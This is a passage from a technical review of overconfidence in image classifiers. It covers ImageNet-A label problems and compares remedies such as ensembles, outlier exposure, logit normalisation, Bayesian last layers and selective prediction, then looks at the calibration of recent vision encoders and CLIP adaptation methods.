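Filtering with a stronger model makes the labelling problem worse. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard mostly from existing test sets, including ImageNet-A. They kept images that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, got wrong in all 324 crops of the image. From the initial 13,925 images, they removed 295 that were obviously unusable, 2,280 that failed human review, and 370 from classes that overlap too much. They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still faulty.

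That estimate is for ImageNet-Hard, not ImageNet-A, but it fits Phang and colleagues' finding that stronger filters leave more disputed labels. As a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but the faulty labels remain and so make up a growing share of its apparent errors.

### How common are confident errors?

ImageNet-A shows that networks make confident errors on clear, unaltered photographs, and that networks of different designs share many errors. It can't show how often such errors occur in practice, because its makers searched for errors until they had enough for the dataset.

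If a network fails in this way on one photograph in 100, researchers would have to search about 750,000 photographs to find 7,500 errors. If another network fails on one in 10,000, they would have to search about 75 million. Both searches could end with the same 7,500 photographs and the same score of zero, even though the first network fails 100 times as often.

To estimate how often such errors occur, researchers would need a random sample of the photographs a system receives in use, including those it classifies correctly. The same sample would show whether the system is overconfident in use. For a wildlife photo classifier, researchers could label several thousand uploads chosen at random, regardless of how the network classified them.

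## Which remedies lower confidence on unfamiliar images?

A useful remedy has to lower confidence much more on unfamiliar images than on the ones the network usually gets right. Lowering confidence on all images is easy. For example, dividing all of an ImageNet network's logits by a million would bring its confidence to about 0.1% on every picture.

### Averaging several networks

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the main remedies of the time, including temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, and several approximate Bayesian methods, some of which changed only the last layer. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

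With every method, accuracy fell and calibration got worse as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling kept expected calibration error (ECE) low under light distortion, but ECE rose sharply under heavy distortion. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on distorted photographs and, under heavier distortion, the lowest ECE.

To build an ensemble, researchers train the same design several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. They then average the probabilities of the *M* networks:

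$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Suppose an ensemble averages the predictions of three networks that choose among three classes, and each network gives 0.9 to its answer and 0.05 to each of the other two. If all three agree, the ensemble's confidence is still 0.9. If two agree, it is 0.62, and if each picks a different class, it is 0.33. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where the networks disagree, which should happen more often on unfamiliar images.

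The benefit of an ensemble doesn't come from size alone. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, it did no better under medium or heavy distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, and larger ensembles of up to 50 helped a little more. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

The comparison also gives a reason to distrust results from small datasets. A Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

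Ensembles are still far from calibrated under heavy distortion. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the comparison with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At the strongest distortion, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.206. If it was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, its average confidence was about 78%. BatchEnsemble, a version that needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights, barely improved calibration because its members rarely disagreed.

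Neither study used ImageNet-A or ImageNet-O. Different networks misclassify many of the same ImageNet-A photographs, but they can predict different wrong classes. An ensemble would then lower confidence, but not if every member predicted the same wrong class, such as "manhole cover".

### Training on other photographs

CEDA and ACET, which train a network to be unsure about noise, had almost no effect on most unfamiliar photographs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real photographs instead. They took a trained classifier and trained it further on its own labelled photographs together with photographs of other things, called outliers. The loss has two parts:

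$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The first part is the usual loss on labelled photographs. The second is a penalty on each outlier *x*′ that is lowest when all *K* classes get the same probability. With three classes, the penalty is 2.03 for probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.10 for equal probabilities. For images, λ was 0.5.

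The outliers for CIFAR came from a huge collection of small web images. Those for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, came from ImageNet-22K, excluding the images in ImageNet-1K. The researchers then tested the networks on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

| Trained on | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
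| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |

On Tiny ImageNet, AUPR rose from 27.2% to 79.3%. The test had one unfamiliar image for every five ordinary ones, the same ratio as the ImageNet-O test, so chance AUPR was also 16.67%. These results predate ImageNet-O. Repeating the experiment on ImageNet-O would require different outliers, because the ones used here came from ImageNet-22K, as do ImageNet-O's photographs.

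### Creating outliers by optimal transport

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (January 2026), Tang, Du and colleagues generate outliers from the training set, so they need no second collection of photographs. They aim for images that lie between classes, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

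1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each training photograph into a code. For ImageNet, the code is a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. The algorithm computes the cheapest way to move an even spread of points onto these codes. This divides the space into cells, one per photograph. A point *z* belongs to the photograph whose code *y*ᵢ gives the largest value of *y*ᵢ·*z* + *h*ᵢ. The algorithm adjusts the offsets *h*ᵢ until every cell receives the same share of points.
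3. At the border between two cells, the destination jumps from one code to another. The algorithm keeps the 10% of borders where the two codes differ most in direction.
4. It blends the codes on either side of such a border and decodes the result into an image, which might look partly like a dog and partly like a cat.
5. These images make up half of each training batch, with a loss meant to spread the classifier's confidence evenly over all classes.

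Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of unfamiliar images: objects, wildlife, two collections of scenes, and textures. The last two columns of the table give the averages over those sets. CODES creates outliers by mixing classes, and VOS creates them among the network's internal features.

| Training | Test error | Average confidence on ImageNet | MMC on unfamiliar images | FPR95 |
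|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.87% | 79.70% | 44.1% | 65.2% |
| CEDA | 24.72% | 79.87% | 44.1% | 64.7% |
| ACET | 25.15% | 78.91% | 43.6% | 66.8% |
| CODES | 27.71% | 81.39% | 39.8% | 64.5% |
| VOS | 24.73% | 82.60% | 43.0% | 64.1% |
| Optimal transport | 26.43% | 88.93% | 37.9% | 63.2% |

Optimal transport lowered confidence on unfamiliar images more than the other methods did, but only by about six points, to 37.9%, which is still far above the ideal of 0.1%. The share of unfamiliar images that passed the threshold fell by just two points. It also made the network misclassify about 26 more of every thousand ordinary photographs.

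Tang and colleagues treat higher confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs as an improvement, but confidence rose by nine points while accuracy fell to 73.57%, which left average confidence 15.4 points above accuracy. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, yet they report 2.71%. These figures can't all come from the same predictions, so the claim that the method preserves calibration on familiar images is doubtful.

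The effect was much larger on small images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on house numbers fell from 84% to 13%; with outlier exposure, it was 56%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training data, it fell only from 86% to 65%; with outlier exposure, it was 81%. The researchers did not run outlier exposure on ImageNet or test any of the methods on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-O. OpenImage-O, one of their five sets, is a different collection from ImageNet-O.

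### When test images differ from the outliers

Nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar image, so these methods depend on how well training on some outliers helps a network detect others. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers, it became better at detecting emojis and letters. But when they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

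In Tang and colleagues' comparison, outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on ordinary noise from 86% to the ideal 10%, but confidence was still 91% on noise that an algorithm had optimised to raise it. Rashid and colleagues show, on a simple two-class problem, that a network trained with outlier exposure has low confidence just outside the training data but high confidence again farther away.

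A poor choice of outliers can even reverse a detector's ranking. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested an existing detector that uses a classifier's internal features and learns from examples to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The classifier was a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the unfamiliar test images were photographs of scenes. The detector's AUROC was 99% when it had learned from other photographs of scenes but only 3% when it had learned from images of house numbers, which means it rated almost every scene as more familiar than an ordinary CIFAR-100 photograph. Plain softmax confidence scored 84%. The same change of outliers did no harm with an older classifier, VGG16.

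A confidence correction may carry over to new conditions more easily when it only has to judge how strange an image is. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, trained such a correction for a robot car on artificially altered images. Under four real faults, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative.

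### Normalising the logits

Ordinary training can lower the loss by making all the logits larger. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, remove this option by dividing the logits by their overall length during training:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\|z\|)}}, \qquad \|z\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j z_j^2}$$

The loss now depends only on the direction of the logits, so logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the same loss as logits of 6, 0 and 0. The constant τ, 0.04 for CIFAR-10, sets the size of the normalised logits. After training, the network computes its confidence by applying ordinary softmax to the unnormalised logits.

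On CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images that passed the 95% threshold fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, averaged over six test sets, while accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 79.8% to 58.5%. However, when a CIFAR-100 network was shown photographs of scenes, the share fell by less than one percentage point.

The method works because the logits stay longer on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Their average length was 1.48 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.49 on house numbers, compared with 12.80 and 10.91 after ordinary training. Small logits are not enough by themselves. When Wei and colleagues tried a simple penalty on long logits, the average lengths fell to 1.90 and 1.74, almost the same for both kinds of image, and detection got worse.

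Logit normalisation makes the raw confidence badly calibrated. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3.20% to 66.95%, because the network was right about 95% of the time but its average confidence was about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.41%, slightly lower than a normally trained network's ECE after the same correction.

That correction also raises confidence on unfamiliar images. As a rough calculation, if the leading logit equals the average length and the other nine are zero, confidence is 33% on familiar photographs and 15% on house numbers. Rescaling the logits to bring confidence on the familiar photographs to 95% raises confidence on house numbers to 38%.

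Wei and colleagues give no proof about confidence on unfamiliar images. The trained network still computes confidence from unbounded logits, so it can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. The researchers trained only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and did not test on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-O.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

An ordinary "none of these" class doesn't solve the problem of distant inputs, because its logit grows no faster than the others and another class may overtake it. Rashid and colleagues make it grow faster by computing it from the squares of the features *g*ⱼ that enter the last layer:

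$$z_{K+1} = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

Suppose there is only one feature, *g*. An ordinary class has a logit of 5*g*, and the extra class has a logit of 0.1*g*². At *g* = 10, the ordinary class has the higher logit, 50 to 10. At *g* = 50, both logits are 250, and at *g* = 100, the extra class has the higher logit, 1,000 to 500.

Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can approach 100% confidence as an input's pixel values grow without limit. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually gets the highest score for almost every input, under a condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

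These guarantees hold only in the limit, so in the example they would still hold even if the extra class overtook the ordinary one only at *g* = 50 million. For the extra class to recognise unfamiliar images at ordinary distances, researchers have to train it on a set of outliers, so its success there again depends on which outliers they choose.

The guarantees therefore don't cover photographs in ImageNet-A or ImageNet-O, whose pixel values lie in the normal range. Every ImageNet-A image belongs to one of the classifier's original classes, so the extra class could at best turn a wrong answer into a refusal.

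### A range of weights for the last layer

Ordinary training picks one value for each weight, even if other values would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian treatment averages the predictions over a range of plausible weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that doing this for just the last layer is enough to limit confidence on inputs far from the training data.

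They start with a trained network and place a Gaussian distribution around its last layer's weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change of weights would raise the training loss sharply, and wide where it would make little difference. This is called a Laplace approximation. For two classes, the averaged logit is approximately

$$z(x) = \frac{\mu\cdot\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

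where φ is the list of features, μ the trained weights and Σ the covariance of the Gaussian. Far from the data, the features grow and the top of the fraction grows with them. The bottom eventually grows at the same rate, so the logit levels off.

Take a single feature and a trained weight of 2. The table shows confidence for three variances of the weight.

| Feature value | Variance 0 (ordinary network) | Variance 1 | Variance 16 |
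|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 68% |
| 10 | above 99.9999% | 96% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 96% | 69% |

Kristiadi and colleagues' proof covers two-class ReLU networks. It guarantees a confidence limit below 100%, but that limit can be high, as with a variance of 1. A larger variance lowers the limit but also lowers confidence near the training data. The predicted class stays the same because dividing the logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

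There is no proof for more than two classes, only experiments. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. With a digit network, confidence stayed at 99.9%, so the two-class result doesn't carry over reliably. Treating all layers of the digit network in a similar way reduced its confidence to 55.6%.

The method lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers, which are at a normal distance, from 62.5% to 45.9%. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test photographs, from 97.1% to 92.8%, and made the network hardly any better at separating the two kinds of image (AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4%).

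The method takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, it took 23 seconds to fit, with no retraining, and predictions for the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer versions took 100 seconds or more. However, the researchers used noise images to choose the overall width of the Gaussian, so the result may also depend on that choice.

Ovadia and colleagues had found that two other last-layer methods, dropout and variational inference, did worse than an ordinary network on distorted photographs and house numbers. Those results don't directly contradict Kristiadi and colleagues, who used a Laplace approximation, but they show that not every Bayesian last layer helps. Kristiadi and colleagues did not test their method on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-O.

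### Declining to answer

Selective prediction leaves the classifier unchanged and lets it answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Capelli and colleagues' vision transformer classified 86.64% of CIFAR-100 test photographs correctly. A threshold that let through 95% of its correct answers also let through 57% of its wrong ones. Out of 10,000 photographs, the model would therefore classify about 8,230 correctly and 760 incorrectly, and leave the rest unanswered.

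| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a threshold | 8,664 | 1,336 | 86.6% |
| Answers above the threshold | 8,231 | 762 | 91.5% |
| Declined | 433 | 574 | |

The system avoids 574 errors but also loses 433 correct answers. This is worthwhile if an error is much worse than having to ask a person, but more than half of the errors remain.

Selective prediction, in which a network answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, depends on how the confidence scores rank the photographs. Squaring every score would change the calibration but not the ranking, so a threshold of 0.64 would select the same photographs as 0.8 did before. If a network gives every photograph the same confidence, no threshold can separate its correct answers from its errors, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

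*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the transformer had ranked its answers perfectly, the 8,993 answers above the threshold would have included all 8,664 right ones, and their accuracy would have been 96.3% instead of 91.5%. The paper proves that recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order can't close this gap.

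With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of answers by confidence, but in the paper's experiments it improved calibration without improving this ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which summarises the same work, reports that the ranking improved only with corrections that could reorder the answers, for example by using the network's features. Shifted data caused a further loss, which required more robust training to address.

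Calibration helps an operator choose a confidence threshold. If confidence is calibrated, at most about 5% of the answers above 0.95 should be wrong, so the operator can choose a threshold without labelling new photographs. This error estimate no longer holds on shifted images, and the operator needs a labelled sample of them to choose a threshold.

The AURRA scores on ImageNet-A already test selective prediction. By that measure, declining to answer the least confident cases would not have helped the ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, but would have removed many of the largest Instagram network's errors. On ImageNet-O, a threshold on ResNet-50's confidence would have rejected ordinary photographs about as often as unknown objects.

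## Are recent vision models still overconfident on these images?

The best recent models classify about nine in ten ImageNet-A photographs correctly, so they can be only slightly overconfident on this set overall. Some weaker networks are also fairly well calibrated on it. But adjusting a model to improve its accuracy, or its calibration on ordinary photographs, can make it overconfident on ImageNet-A.

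### Accuracy in 2025

The highest scores on ImageNet-A come from vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained at Meta on 5.4 billion public web images and their short descriptions. That encoder got 92.6% of ImageNet-A right, and SigLIP 2, a similar encoder, got 90.5%.

Both scores are zero-shot, meaning the models did not train on ImageNet's labels for the task. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A text encoder uses several short phrases containing each class name to produce a list of numbers for that class. The model then picks the class whose list is most similar to the image's list. To get a confidence, it multiplies the similarities by a fixed factor and applies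 softmax. With a factor of 100 and two classes, similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 become logits of 30 and 27, and the confidence in the first class is 95%.

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces an encoder that learns from images without captions or labels. It can't match images with class names by itself, so the researchers used ImageNet-1K to train a linear classifier on its output. They did the same for other encoders.

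| Encoder | Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder | Classifier trained on ImageNet-1K | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | Classifier trained on ImageNet-1K | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Classifier trained on ImageNet-1K | 89.1% | 84.6% |

The zero-shot models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean that ImageNet-A's photographs are easier. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, and ordinary networks already score at least 90% on normal photographs from those classes.

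Training a classifier on ImageNet-1K raised Perception Encoder's accuracy on ordinary photographs by about four points and lowered it on ImageNet-A by about the same amount. The same happened with SigLIP 2. The classifier may have learned misleading cues from ImageNet's photographs, such as the feeders that often appear with hummingbirds. But the scores come from two papers, so differences in testing could explain part of the change.

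### What a nearly solved test can still show

Perception Encoder gets about 555 of the 7,500 photographs wrong, an average of fewer than three per class. Up to 127 of those errors, or 23%, could come from the faulty photographs that Li and colleagues' volunteers rejected. The gap between Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 is about 158 photographs, not much more than the 127 faulty ones. Both models score at or above the roughly 90% estimated for people. ImageNet-A is therefore no longer a reliable way to rank the best models.

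High accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can look. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

If a model is right 92.6% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 7.4 percentage points. Even if it reported 100% confidence for every photograph, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be only 0.074. That is much better than the public ResNet-50's 0.56, but the confidence scores would not help anyone find the model's 555 errors.

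*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of models that state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Across the models, ECE and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.96, so ECE added little information beyond accuracy. The paper mainly uses calibration plots instead, which show the confidence levels at which a model is too sure. For the strongest encoders on ImageNet-A, the share of errors made with high confidence would be more informative than ECE. The published comparisons of Perception Encoder and DINOv3 in the table above cover only accuracy.

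High accuracy limits how much filtering can distort a calibration measurement. If a model fails on only 7.4% of the filtered set, the errors it shares with the filter model can add at most 7.4 points to its average overconfidence.

### Could the models have seen the photographs?

ImageNet-A's photographs came from the web, and the dataset has been public since 2019, so a collection of 5.4 billion public web images could easily include some of them. If a caption named the object, training on that image and caption would give the model the answer and probably raise its confidence.

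Two results make it unlikely that having seen ImageNet-A photographs in training explains most of the progress. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so even if it saw those photographs, it didn't see their labels. Its classifier used only labels from ImageNet-1K, and it still got 86.9% right. Accuracy also rises with size among models trained on the same kind of data. The smallest Perception Encoder scored 62.4%, the middle one 89.0% and the largest 92.6%. The second result is weaker evidence, because the larger models also received higher-resolution images and large models can memorise more.

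One direct check would be to remove every close copy of an ImageNet-A photograph from the training data, retrain the model and compare the scores, but retraining a model of this size would take a great deal of compute. A check that requires less compute would be to compare accuracy on photographs that have a close copy in the training data with accuracy on equally difficult ones that don't.

ImageNet-A also influenced how Bolya and colleagues trained the model. They tried changes to the training recipe one after another and tracked accuracy on six test sets, including ImageNet-A. Raising the final image resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet and an average of 1.4 points across the six sets. Choosing changes this way can favour methods that happen to suit these test sets, although a handful of choices can't fit a model to thousands of individual answers. The model's ImageNet-A score is therefore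 probably a little higher than it would be on a new test of the same difficulty.

### From better calibration to underconfidence

In 2021, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found the first sign that newer designs might be less overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that the leading image networks of the time, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors, and that their calibration worsened less on shifted images. Accuracy and calibration seemed to be improving together, contrary to what Guo and colleagues had seen in 2017.

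Hekler and colleagues checked in 2025 whether this trend had continued. They compared three older networks with three that they call current-generation.

| Network | Group | Pretraining before ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | None |
| Swin Transformer | Older | None |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | Older | ImageNet-21K |
| ConvNeXt | Current | ImageNet-22K |
| BEiT | Current | ImageNet-22K, partly by filling in hidden parts of images |
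| EVA | Current | ImageNet-22K, by filling in hidden parts of images |

"Current" is relative, since all three newer designs are several years old and much smaller than the largest Perception Encoder.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the ViT had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident, whereas earlier networks had been overconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at nearly every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

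The researchers then tested the networks on 97 shifted sets. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of distortion, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected the same way as the original ImageNet.

As the distortions became stronger, accuracy fell for every network. The older networks' ECE rose, as earlier studies had found, but the newer networks' ECE fell. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-V2, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

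On ImageNet-A, the older networks became extremely overconfident, while the newer networks' expected calibration error stayed about the same as on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt's error fell slightly, and the network remained underconfident. The result for ResNet-50 is unsurprising, because the photographs were chosen from those that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The ViT and the Swin Transformer are fairer comparisons, although they may share many of ResNet-50's errors.

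### Two errors that cancel

Hekler and colleagues attribute the stable ECE to two errors that offset each other. As images become less like the training data, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, which makes a calibrated network overconfident. If the network starts out underconfident, the same change first brings its confidence closer to its accuracy, so ECE can fall even as the network gets more answers wrong.

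Suppose a network is right on 86% of ordinary photographs and its confidence on them is always 77%. On shifted photographs, its accuracy and confidence both fall to 60%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) drops from 0.09 to zero, even though its confidence fell by only 17 points while its accuracy fell by 26.

We can correct the network with temperature scaling, fitted on the ordinary photographs. The network is underconfident on those photographs, so the fitted temperature is below one. It is about 0.93 if each photograph has one leading logit and the others are zero. The table shows the effect on both sets.

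| Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence before | Error before | Confidence after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | −9 points | 86% | 0 |
| Shifted | 60% | 60% | 0 | 72% | +12 points |

The correction repairs calibration on ordinary photographs by removing the underconfidence that had protected the network on shifted ones.

Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and three other corrections on 10% of the ImageNet validation photographs. The corrections worked well for ConvNeXt on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-V2, but they raised its ECE on ImageNet-A. They made EVA's calibration worse even on ImageNet-V2. On the distorted photographs, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth distortion strength and by 0.034 at the fifth.

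More flexible corrections had the same problem. Isotonic regression and splines, which can adjust different confidence levels by different amounts, beat temperature scaling on ordinary photographs. Their advantage shrank as the shift grew, and for the ViT under the strongest distortions they did worse than temperature scaling. They fit the original relationship between confidence and accuracy more closely, but that relationship no longer held after the shift.

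The corrections still helped ResNet-50 and the ViT on ImageNet-A, though less than on ImageNet-V2. This is consistent with the same explanation. When an older network is overconfident on ordinary photographs, the correction lowers its confidence, which also helps on shifted images, although they require a larger reduction.

However, cancellation can't fully explain the newer networks' results. Their confidence rose less relative to accuracy than the older networks' confidence did. They also had lower ECE than the older networks on severely shifted images after correction, which removed the advantage of starting out underconfident, so some of the improvement is real. To separate this improvement from cancellation, a study should report average confidence minus accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. In the example, that difference rises by 9 points before correction and by 12 afterwards,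 so the network gets worse under shift either way, even if its ECE doesn't show it.

Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt where reliable calibration matters, with a simple correction such as temperature scaling for ordinary images. Their results show that these two recommendations conflict if the same system is also used on images like those in ImageNet-A. Someone who expects such images might prefer to skip the correction and leave the network underconfident, though a person would then have to check more answers that were already correct.

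### The reversal on medical images

The newer networks' advantage did not carry over fully to medicine. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet, for four tasks:

- detecting breast cancer in 780 ultrasound images
- telling apart seven types of skin lesion in 10,015 photographs
- diagnosing pneumonia from 5,586 chest X-rays of children
- sorting 109,309 scans of the retina into four groups

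The ViT was better calibrated than ConvNeXt on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on all four medical tasks the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The researchers suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and the signs of disease are often fine local details. They did not test this explanation separately.

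The corrections also worked less well on three of the four tasks than on ImageNet, and about as well on the fourth, skin lesions. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on these tasks, whereas isotonic regression and splines had been best on ImageNet.

The most informative test used skin photographs with 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Calibration error rose along with classification error for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Those two had avoided this on ImageNet, so their designs alone can't explain the earlier result. Skin photographs have little in common with most of ImageNet-22K, and Hekler and colleagues conclude that the difference came from training, particularly from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

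That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The ViT was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, yet its calibration got worse on shifted photographs. The newer networks' stronger regularisation and data augmentation may also have contributed. The medical fine-tuning used a different procedure, but ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the distorted skin photographs, so its design may help too.

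Good calibration on ImageNet-A is little evidence that a network fine-tuned on a hospital's own scans will be well calibrated. The hospital would have to measure calibration on those scans, including poor-quality ones and ones from different machines.

### Vision-language models on ImageNet-A

Models that match images with text can be fairly well calibrated on ImageNet-A without being very accurate. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a CLIP model with a base-sized vision transformer. Zero-shot, it classified 47.8% of ImageNet-A images correctly, with an ECE of 8.3%. Its ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 2.0%, so the shift to ImageNet-A did harm calibration, but much less than it did for the early networks.

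The Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 that Orhan tested in 2019 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-A, 45.4%, but an RMS calibration error of 26.8%. RMS error and ECE aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. One possible reason is that the Instagram network, unlike CLIP, was fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, which tends to raise confidence.

CLIP's good calibration is easy to lose. Jiang and colleagues applied five methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a model or its predictions using the unlabelled test images. For example, some rewrite the text that describes each class, and others compare each image with earlier test images. The table shows the results on ImageNet-A, with two corrections.

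| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with entropy correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 47.8% | 8.3% | | |
| TPT | 52.0% | 16.7% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| TPS | 58.3% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| TDA | 49.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| DPE | 58.1% | 35.3% | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| DLAE | 59.0% | 34.1% | 21.5% | 11.1% |

Every method raised accuracy but made calibration much worse. With DPE, the model was right on 58% of the photographs, and its average confidence was about 93% if it was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. This 2026 result shows serious overconfidence on ImageNet-A, although the underlying CLIP design dates from 2021.

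To see where the overconfidence came from, Jiang and colleagues looked at photographs where adaptation did not change the model's answer. These made up 61% to 90% of ImageNet-A for the four methods they examined. Adaptation could not change accuracy on these photographs, but it raised average confidence by 9 to 30 points.

With TPS, confidence on these photographs rose by 29.7 points, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 20.3. If CLIP had been overconfident at every confidence level before TPS, ECE would have risen by at least as much as confidence. CLIP must therefore have been underconfident at some levels, so part of the increase corrected underconfidence and the rest produced overconfidence.

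Their remedy compares the model's predictions for each photograph before and after adaptation. If adaptation made the probabilities more concentrated, the method raises the temperature for that photograph until their entropy, a measure of spread, returns to its original value. Otherwise it changes nothing. Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the accuracy gain remains. On ImageNet-A this reduced ECE to between 8.2% and 11.1%, close to that of the unadapted model. Ordinary temperature scaling did slightly better for TDA but much worse for the three most accurate methods.

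The entropy correction assumes that the original model's uncertainty was about right. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of common objects, zero-shot CLIP was underconfident. DPE happened to correct this and lowered ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%. Restoring the original uncertainty raised ECE to 5.4%.

Prompt tuning may harm calibration less. It uses a few labelled photographs per class to adjust the text side of the model, or both the text and image sides. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.5% on ImageNet-A for a CLIP model tuned with the MaPLe method, and 2.2% with two added training penalties. Accuracy was about 68% in both cases.

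This result suggests that tuned models can be well calibrated on these photographs, but it isn't strong evidence. The paper has one table for classes used in tuning and another for new classes, yet MaPLe's accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-A are identical in both, at 68.31% and 2.52%. Two different groups of photographs are unlikely to give the same results to the second decimal place. The accuracy is also about 20 points above that of zero-shot CLIP with the same vision transformer, perhaps because the model chose among fewer classes.

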